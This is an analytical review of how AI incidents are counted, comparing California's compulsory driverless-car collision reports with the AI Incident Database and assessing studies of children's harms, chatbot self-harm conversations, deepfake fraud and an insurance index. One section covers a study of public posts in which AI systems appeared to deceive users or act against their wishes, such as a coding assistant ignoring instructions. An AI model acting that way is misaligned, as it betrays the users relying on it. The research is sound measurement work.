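*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts workplace risks from AI agents into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, adding a new category when a group of scenarios fits nowhere. It uses 8,356 machine-generated scenarios, 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. Most of the material was imaginary, so a new category does not necessarily mean that the harm had occurred.

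A simpler method is to let the model answer "none of these". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) gave three language models this option when they sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of weakness in language-model software. A person still needs to check these answers, because an incident that fits none of the categories does not always reveal a new risk. For example, a biased hiring tool fell outside those 20 categories, but it clearly belongs under discrimination in MIT's taxonomy.

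MIT's researchers have suggested scoring how relevant each category is to an incident, mainly to capture incidents that involve several risks. The same scores could help find risks that aren't listed. An incident with low scores in all 24 subdomains would be worth examining, and several similar incidents would be a good reason to add a 25th subdomain.

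## Driverless-car collisions and what the incident record misses

To measure how much an incident database misses, researchers need a separate, more complete count of the same events. Nobody has such a count for most kinds of AI harm, including deepfakes, but California requires companies to report collisions involving self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's records and found that the two had very little in common.

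### Why cars allow such a test

Companies testing autonomous vehicles on California's roads had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or injured anyone, or face penalties. They also had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven autonomously. Collisions therefore entered the state's records even if no journalist covered them, and the mileage provides the exposure E in N = E × h × s.

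Collision counts alone can make test vehicles seem to be getting more dangerous even when their collision rate per mile is falling. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). Its collision list shows about 135 collisions in those months, or roughly 15 per million miles (California DMV, 2026). Over the previous four years, test vehicles covered 23.4 million miles and had about 490 listed collisions, or 21 per million. Collisions per year therefore rose by about a tenth, while the rate per mile fell by more than a quarter.

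The state's list has gaps too. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. The AI Incident Database has the case as Incident 726, but the state lists Cruise collisions on October 6 and 27 and none on October 2. This may be because the rule in force at the time, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, applied to cars operating under a testing permit and did not cover cars that a company had moved into commercial service.

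Under rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, companies must also report collisions of cars in commercial service and report mileage monthly or quarterly, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). But the collision reports now follow a federal order, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has added a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe driverless crashes. Minor collisions may therefore no longer appear in the state's list, and anyone who repeats the comparison with newer data will have to allow for the change.

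### Almost no match between the two series

Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly totals from January 2019 to February 2025. They also used an algorithm to find when each series shifted to a new level.

| | AI Incident Database | Reports to California |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0 to 4 | 0 to 22 |
| Shifts in level | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

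The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. One series therefore accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other.

Late news coverage does not explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction, the strongest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind. This fell just short of statistical significance, so a weak relationship remains possible, but even a correlation of 0.199 would account for only 4% of the variation. The database's counts also seem to use the dates of the events rather than of the articles, in which case late coverage should have had little effect on them.

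Incident counts can fail to show that a major operator has left the road. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after the dragging, and the state lists no Cruise collision after October 27. Yet the AI Incident Database has slightly more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference is well within the range of chance.

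### From 15.3% agreement to a kappa of 0.062

The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases modeled on the stages of an epidemic. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rare events and rapid expansion to harm that is persistent or has become rare again under effective controls. The rules depend on how a month's count compares with the average and whether the counts are rising. The researchers applied them to each series separately and measured the agreement with kappa:

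κ = (p<sub>observed</sub> − p<sub>chance</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>chance</sub>)

The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months. To find the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the share of months that each phase has in one series by its share in the other, then adds the six products. The result was 9.7%, so:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 = 0.062

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The database therefore achieved about 6% of the possible improvement over chance. It matched in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Unlike the weighted kappa in the MIT pilot, this version gives no credit for near misses.

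This score is low partly because the database had no driverless-car incident in 46 of the months. Those months were assigned to the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the state's series never entered, so they could not match. Even if every other month had matched, kappa would have been only about 0.4. Agreement was still poor in the 39 months when the database did have an incident, with 13 matches against an expected eight.

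The calculation also contains errors. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, but Abraham and colleagues give their results for 85. The extra 11 months would extend the period to January 2026. If the researchers had no incident data for those months, the months would have counted as having no incidents, which would have lowered the agreement. The researchers also state that California had at least one collision every month, but the state's list shows none in April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. Correcting these errors would probably still leave the database with a poor result, but they make the third decimal place of 0.062 meaningless.

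### How much of the mismatch is bias

The database had 39 driverless-car incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, against about 490 collisions on the state's list. Even if all 39 were on that list, the database included only about 8% of the collisions, so s is roughly 0.08 or less. Some of the 39 were probably not on the state's list, because the researchers' incident series includes Teslas with a human driver supervising and events outside California.

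An analyst who calculated a collision rate from the database would get 1.67 per million miles instead of 21. Abraham and colleagues note that 1.67 is comparable to the rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, though they urge caution. The similarity is a coincidence, and neither figure can fairly be compared with the human rate, because 1.67 omits most collisions and 21 includes scrapes that nobody would report to the police.

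Even an unbiased sample this small would track the monthly totals poorly. If the database had recorded a random 8% of the collisions on the state's list, chance would largely determine which months had one incident and which had none. Given how much the state's totals vary, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The measured correlation of 0.123 is lower, which suggests that biased selection and the difference in scope weakened it further, but the small number of incidents accounts for much of the weakness.

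### Could experts see what the counts miss?

Abraham and colleagues concluded that calculations based on the database alone are inadequate, but argue that people who know the industry could still learn a lot from the individual reports. To demonstrate this, they left out the Tesla cases, concentrated on California and looked for events that marked a change in how many driverless cars were on the road. They chose three: Waymo's first recorded collision in the state, in February 2016; a Cruise crash in June 2022, which they took as a sign that a competitor had arrived; and the dragging in October 2023, after which Cruise withdrew.

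Incident reports are worth reading as well as counting. The reports on Incident 726 explain why Cruise stopped driving, while the number of incidents rose slightly just as Cruise's collisions ended.

The exercise is a weak test, though, because the only people who tried to find the turning points were researchers who already knew the industry's history. One of them, McGregor, founded the database. The researchers had also analyzed the state's data in the same paper, although they set it aside for this exercise.

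The dates match the state's data only loosely. The first falls before the comparison begins. The shift nearest to June 2022 came six months earlier, in December 2021, and Cruise was already operating by then, since the state lists collisions involving its cars as far back as 2019. October 2023 is a better match, two months after the August shift. None of the dates is near the other three shifts, including the one in April 2020, which probably reflects the pandemic. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds changes in deployment rather than in how dangerous each car is.

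A fairer test would ask people who had not followed the industry to read the reports and write down when they thought something had changed, before seeing the compulsory data. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as correct dates. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to believe that reading the reports helps explain a known change, but not that it would reliably reveal an unknown one.

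### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a public database, which help explain why some collisions are missing. The table follows two cases through these filters. The first is an imaginary scrape between a driverless test car and a parked van in San Francisco. In the second, which comes from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes.

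| Filter | What has to happen | The scraped van | The credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The van has a visible dent | Each applicant sees only one refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The company knows the car was driving itself | The refusal may not mention a model |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The law requires a form | The bank may never compare postcodes |
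| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The state publishes the form | No applicant has the money to pursue a case |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No newspaper covers it, and nobody submits the form | No journalist covers it, so there is nothing to pick up |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Property damage qualifies if the car helped cause it | A statistical pattern alone is an "issue", not an incident |

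The scrape passes the first four filters because California law requires the company to record and disclose it. It usually fails at capture. The database does accept official notices, which is how it came to include a bus that hit a wall in Toyooka without injuring anyone. Editors could close much of the gap by importing the state's whole list, which held 915 reports by January 2026. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, so the import would have increased its total by about 60%, mostly with minor bumps, and made other incidents harder to find. Leaving out most scrapes suits the database's purpose of helping people learn from failures, but it makes its counts unreliable.

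Some of the missing collisions may also fall outside the database's definition of an incident. California's rule covers a test car "in any manner involved" in a collision arising from its operation, which could include a car that a human driver hits from behind. The database's editors would probably exclude such a collision, because the same driver might well have hit an ordinary car.

The credit model can fail at any of the six stages. If it cost 10,000 people an extra $200 a year each in interest, the total harm would be $2 million a year, far more than the damage to a dented van. The bank might still replace the model before anyone noticed the pattern. Even if a researcher proved the bias from the bank's data, they would need to identify a specific event to get it into the database.

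An event has to pass all six filters to be recorded, so the shares that pass each one multiply. If two-thirds of events passed each filter, fewer than 9% would pass all six, which is close to the largest share of California's collisions that the database can have recorded. The biases also compound, because someone who is poor, lives far from a major newsroom and speaks a language that few contributors read is at a disadvantage at several filters. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an American user to get through easily once it goes viral. They place lawsuits over biased algorithms and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for security reasons somewhere in between.

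Comparing kinds of harm by their number of records is risky. New laws such as California's SB 53 do little to correct the problem because they cover only a few very serious kinds of event.

### Harms to children that build up slowly

The same problem appears in the largest collection of AI incidents involving children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the public database AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members labelled each incident with the main harm to the child and the main failure behind it.

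Sexualised depictions were the most common specific harm, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported rather than what harms children most. A fake nude image that spreads through a school has a date, a victim and often a police investigation, while a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may have none of these. The researchers' codebook also included a label for desensitization, which is gradual too, but they did not apply it to any incident.

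Slow harm can enter the record when it ends in a sudden event. In one case from 2024, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. Because the researchers code the reported outcome, they labelled the harm as loss of life and noted his dependence on the chatbot only in the label for the type of failure. A case of the same dependence without such an outcome would probably not appear in the record.

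The argument that databases undercount slow harms is convincing, but the study does not measure by how much. Measuring the undercount would require an independent count, like the one for driverless cars, perhaps from repeated surveys of children. None of the incident records includes a child's own account, because each incident reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. No compulsory channel exists for reporting AI incidents that involve children.

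The total of 1,331 may instead be too high, because about 86% of the records come from the OECD's monitor, which often splits one event into several records. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but acknowledge that related events may remain as separate entries. Their harm labels are moderately reliable, with an agreement of 0.73 on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement on the type of failure was only 0.67, so they treat those findings as provisional.

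### Collecting cases from public posts

Researchers can avoid relying on news coverage by looking for evidence that users publish themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried this in *Scheming in the wild* for cases in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or work against the user's wishes. They argue that news-based databases suit these cases badly because journalists prefer novel, emotional stories with a measurable harm, and a coding assistant that ignores an instruction seldom makes such a story. A report can also take months to enter a database, while an emergency response might need it within hours.

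Reporting delays also varied widely among the driverless-car incidents. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, but the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days. A minority of very late articles therefore accounts for most of the average.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside signs of deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the other 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how credible and serious the evidence was. Of these, 895 scored at least 5. The researchers then merged posts that seemed to describe the same event, which left 698 incidents.

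Many of these cases would be hard to find in the press, and readers can often inspect the conversation itself instead of a reporter's summary. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so raising the threshold by one point would remove almost three-quarters of them. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the model agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). This supports the model's reading of the posts but doesn't show that what people posted was true.

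Screenshots are easy to fake. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but they did not routinely contact the people who had posted. A link to a conversation on the chatbot company's own site is harder to forge, though it may not show what the user was trying to provoke. Merging duplicates is also imperfect, because people can describe the same failure in very different words, and reports of separate failures can look almost identical.

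Public posts have their own selection bias. The user has to notice the problem, keep evidence, use X and be willing to post, which favours programmers and people already interested in AI safety. The method would miss both the scraped van and the credit model, because neither the van's owner nor the loan applicant has a conversation with the AI system to post.

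## Chatbots, deepfakes and cyberattacks: when records can show a trend

Under the formula N = E × h × s, the count of AI incidents (N) can rise because of more use (E), more harm per use (h) or more complete recording (s). Compulsory reports help to separate these factors for California's test cars, but nobody has equivalent figures for chatbots or scams, so researchers have to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for making these estimates, with rules for when to abandon an estimate.

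### A precise question and two separate estimates

The analyst first writes a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. A question that is too narrow, such as one about completed suicides by teenagers, will match few records and leave out many similar cases involving adults.

The analyst then estimates the total harm, H, and the exposure, E, for each of two consecutive periods. H includes the events that no database recorded, so the analyst can divide it by E to get the harm rate, h, without knowing s. The incident databases give only a minimum for H.

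The best estimates come from an authoritative count, such as compulsory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and usage figures, or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst makes no estimate. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to place the harm in one of four categories.

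| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Measures for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

The estimates are rough, so the analyst also gives a range for each one. Software then draws random values from those ranges many times and classifies each draw. A draw counts as unclassifiable if exposure or the harm rate changes by less than about 5%.

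The method lowers the weight of all four trajectories when the draws disagree about direction. Suppose exposure rose in nearly every draw, while the harm rate fell in 82% of draws, rose in 14% and barely changed in the rest. The method subtracts 14 from 82 and gives the four trajectories a combined weight of 68%. Of that, about 58 percentage points go to "mitigating" and 10 to "escalating". The remaining 32% goes to "unclassifiable".

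### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues print the ratio of harm to exposure upside down. The correct calculation is:

h<sub>2024</sub> = 2.4 million / 4 million = 60%

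h<sub>2025</sub> = 4 million / 12 million = 33%

Harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, or 1.6 million, from the year before, but relevant conversations tripled, so the share that were harmful fell by almost half. This makes the trajectory "mitigating" even though the number of harmful conversations rose. A falling rate may mean that safeguards are improving, but the number of people who need help can still rise.

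The incident records give a very different picture.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms that a language model attributed to those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |

The last row is so large because it sums the model's estimates of how many harms each record described. Nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms came from three general accounts. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, and another was based on an OpenAI statement about its users. An analyst who used these totals as the trend would conclude that the harm had risen sharply, mainly because journalists had covered a few statements about very large groups.

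The two incident databases had almost no influence on the verdict, because a minimum of 10,014, or even 110,025, hardly constrains an estimate of 4 million. The trend comes almost entirely from figures on how people use chatbots and how chatbots respond.

### How much the self-harm estimate depends on OpenAI

The most important assumption is that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to all chatbots. The question covers general-purpose systems such as Claude and Gemini, companion apps such as Replika, and voice assistants such as Siri. A companion app that plays a romantic partner may respond to a suicidal user differently from ChatGPT. The figures also come from OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

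Even with a large error of this kind, the harmful share could still have fallen substantially. If it fell from 60% to 33% for ChatGPT but stayed at 60% for every other chatbot, and the others accounted for a quarter of the conversations in 2025, the overall share would be about 40%. But if OpenAI's own figures exaggerated ChatGPT's improvement, extending them to its competitors would make the overall error larger.

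The exposure estimate is also indirect. No developer publishes the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers worked from surveys on related subjects. Harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harm rate fell only if relevant conversations grew from 4 million to more than about 6.7 million. The estimate of 12 million is well above that threshold, but it relies on survey answers about using chatbots for support rather than a count of conversations.

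Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 58.6% on "mitigating". Their method lowers weights, so this is consistent with the harm rate falling in roughly four out of five draws. The weight allows for errors of the size the researchers specified, so it is too high if they were too confident about OpenAI's figures. In one passage of the paper's discussion, they call the case "escalating", which contradicts their calculation.

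The total of 4 million counts a conversation in which a chatbot fails to discourage a passing dark thought the same as one in which it encourages a suicide. Most of these conversations may have had no physical consequences, so the total should not be read as a count of injuries. Estimating deaths would require a different question and different data.

### Driverless cars across the United States

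The same method produces a firmer result for driverless cars, because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA. The incident rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the cars drove about 3.3 times as far. The method assigns a 91% weight to "mitigating".

Even this result relies on estimated mileage, since there is no official national figure. Waymo occasionally announces a milestone, such as its 200 millionth mile. The researchers estimated Waymo's total for the end of 2025, then scaled it up to the whole industry using two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%.

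In another of the paper's estimates, mileage only doubled, from 78 million to 156 million, while harm rose by about 85%, so the harm rate would have fallen by less than 8%. With the same allowances for error, the method would put roughly 80% of the weight on "unclassifiable". Even a good count of crashes can't establish a trend if the mileage is uncertain.

### Why cyberattacks are unclassifiable

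Deliberate misuse is harder to measure than accidents, because attackers do not declare their attempts and few of the failures leave a public record.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches through AI-enabled cyberattacks. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The AI Incident Database had one matching record for the first year and two for the second, while the OECD's monitor had three and four. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

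They then looked at the annual review of security incidents published by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, but its count for financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of the firm for most of the breaches, and the companies and agencies that give it data change from year to year, so the fall at large firms may be noise.

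Verizon's data contain few failed attacks on large financial firms. In the first year, 87% of the recorded incidents at these firms were confirmed breaches, and in the second year 96% were. Many failed attacks probably went unrecorded, because large firms have to disclose many breaches but can usually deal with a failed attack internally. An analyst who treated Verizon's incidents as all the attacks on these firms would therefore greatly overestimate the attackers' success rate.

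None of the sources separated attacks that used AI from those that did not. The researchers assumed that almost all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way. That may be true, but a rising count would then show little about AI's effect, because the same count would measure cyberattacks in general.

They could not establish the direction of harm or quantify exposure, so they called the case "unclassifiable". They suggest that governments, which receive confidential reports of breaches, may have enough data to do better.

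### Deepfake investment scams and voice cloning

The evidence on deepfake investment scams is better, but it led to two different conclusions. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. These totals include frauds that did not use AI. In 2025, about 4,400 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The center's annual report first included a section on AI that year, so there is no comparable figure for 2024.

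AI was probably involved in more complaints than mention it, because victims may not recognise a deepfake. About 62,000 of the 2025 complaints involved "pig butchering", in which a scammer gains the victim's trust before recommending a fake cryptocurrency investment. The FBI associates this fraud with AI-generated media but does not establish how many of the scammers used it. So the number of AI-enabled frauds among the complaints could be close to 4,400 or more than ten times as high.

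The AI Incident Database had 13 matching records for 2024 and 21 for 2025. A language model attributed between 13 and 1,101 harms to the 2024 records and between 23 and 970,166 to the 2025 records. The upper figure grew nearly 900 times larger with only eight more records.

The classification depends on how exposure is defined. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues define it as the number of attempted scams, including those that fail. Security companies report steep increases in deepfakes, including a 1,300% rise in attempted deepfake fraud at contact centres, but their figures cover different places and kinds of attack. The researchers think attempts probably grew faster than successful scams, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but they chose "unclassifiable" because the evidence was too weak.

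The paper's discussion, however, describes deepfake scams as "escalating" because harm rose sharply while exposure was nearly flat. This makes sense if exposure means the number of people scammers can reach. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and their share of the population has been stable since 2023. If losses rise while the number of potential victims stays the same, each person's risk has increased.

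Both definitions are legitimate, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone worried about being defrauded wants to know the risk per person, while a company that trains people to recognise deepfakes would learn more from the success rate per attempt. Suppose scammers made ten times as many attempts and defrauded twice as many people. The risk to each person would double, but each attempt would be a fifth as likely to succeed.

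Voice-clone fraud is also classed as "escalating" in the discussion, again because harm rose while exposure was nearly flat. The discussion includes no figures for either trend, so this verdict is less well supported than the one on self-harm. It also does not cover whether people have become better at recognising a cloned voice.

Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error are another "unclassifiable" case. The AI Incident Database had six matching records for both 2022 and 2024, but the number of harms attributed to them rose from six to between 15 and 71. Counting records can therefore hide an apparent increase in victims, and in other cases it can exaggerate one.

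### Did deepfakes change in March 2022?

Abraham and colleagues took a different approach to deepfakes. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and tried to remove the effects of use and publicity. They argued that what remained would be a better guide to the underlying risk.

The researchers measured use by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can bookmark a program by giving it a star. They assumed that a star loses half its value every two years, because people stop using old software. They measured publicity by how often people searched Google for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict monthly incidents from these two measures, and an algorithm to look for lasting changes in the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

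It found a jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. For the next 43 months, the adjusted level stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its long-term average. Abraham and colleagues say deepfakes have moved from a dormant phase to a permanent, uncontrolled one.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. Programmers often star code they never run, and most people who make deepfakes through a website or phone app never visit GitHub. A scammer can use one program to make thousands of videos without adding a star. If people moved from GitHub programs to commercial apps, the growth in use would not show up in the stars and would appear in the analysis as an increase in risk.

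The researchers repeated the analysis with stars losing half their value in six or 12 months, and with other changes to the model's settings, and the jump remained. The result therefore doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but every version still relied on stars.

Google searches are an equally incomplete measure of reporting. They may reflect public interest in deepfakes, but they cannot show when the database's editors start looking for deepfakes more closely. If they began adding a larger share of deepfakes in March 2022, the chart would show the same jump.

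Abraham and colleagues' explanation for the date is also doubtful. They connect it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have appeared on GitHub in 2023, which better fits the later surge in raw incidents.

The label "uncontrolled" partly reflects the researchers' judgment. Under their six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counts as "endemic mitigated", meaning persistent but contained. They preferred "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk structurally. They found that the risk fell after TikTok adopted a new policy in August 2020, but incidents were so rare then that a few cases could have produced much of the change.

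The analysis is reasonable evidence of a lasting change in the database's coverage of deepfakes in the early 2020s, but much weaker evidence that each use of a deepfake program became more harmful.

### How a blog post became a "study"

On February 2, 2026, Atherton published one of his regular roundups on the AI Incident Database's blog, covering the 108 incident IDs added over the previous three months. Its first section was titled "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

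The post was an editor's reading of recent additions. Atherton cited about 15 records of scams. In many of them, a deepfake of a celebrity or politician recommends an investment, and a social media advertisement leads the victim to a site that takes their money. He called this the front end of an "industrial fraud stack". He did not estimate how many such scams existed, compare the number with earlier periods or measure how often people saw them.

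The headline may still be true. In Incident 1256, one of the records in the post, scammers used deepfake advertisements to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor. A few cases like that are good evidence that some scammers operate on a large scale, but they do not show that deepfake fraud as a whole had grown. Showing that would require the kind of estimates that Mengesha's team found too uncertain to use.

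Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, treat the episode as a sign that the public wants authoritative statements about AI risks and that the people making them need to be careful. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 professionals working on AI risk, and 42 said they would use trend classifications on a dashboard if they could trust them.

### An insurance index of incidents and use

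Insurers also want to know whether AI is becoming safer, because they have to price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of use. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and its contributors include McGregor and people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

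The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. It gives spending double weight to balance the consumer figures. The incident index combines four series, each of which can change for reasons unrelated to harm.

| Series | What could distort it |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicity brings in more reports, but familiar failures may attract less coverage |
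| OpenAI's enforcement figures | Better detection and duplicate complaints raise the count, and some actions prevented harm |
| Anthropic's enforcement figures | Better detection raises the count, and data on banned accounts are missing for 2023 and partly estimated for 2024 |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | The count depends on lawyers and legal theories, covers mainly the US and includes unproven claims |

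Enforcement figures can also change when a company changes its rules. In 2024 OpenAI removed many shared links after a policy change. The researchers left out these removals because they would have made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to use therefore fell by about 80%:

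3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two of the series left out. It fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. It rose sharply in the other, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and so used only the companies' enforcement figures. The researchers plausibly attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023, but the clear downward trend still depends on including at least one of the two public series.

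The public series may have lagged behind spending for reasons unrelated to safety. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. In the formula, N / E equals h × s, so a fall in either h or s would lower the ratio. Even if harm had grown in proportion to spending, a database with two incident editors could hardly add 25 times as many records in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the stronger of the two biases in that series.

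Some biases in the companies' figures run in the opposite direction. If OpenAI gets better at finding misuse, it will record more cases even when the true rate is constant, so the real improvement would be larger than the index shows.

The closest like-for-like comparison uses OpenAI's figures for both enforcement and usage. From 2024 to 2025, its enforcement count grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by only about 12%. These figures cover one year at one company, and better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. Still, they give much less support to the idea of a dramatic fall in harm per use.

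Measures of use also have problems. Models that reason at length before answering can process far more text per request without a proportional increase in opportunities for harm. Google also processes a lot of text for AI features in its search engine, which are very different from an agent that can spend money or delete files.

Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, because they have only three annual data points and the incident index mixes harms, attempts and allegations. The ratio also doesn't account for severity. They think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Even if incidents per use did fall by 80%, an insurer's expected losses per use would rise if the average incident became more than about five times as costly.
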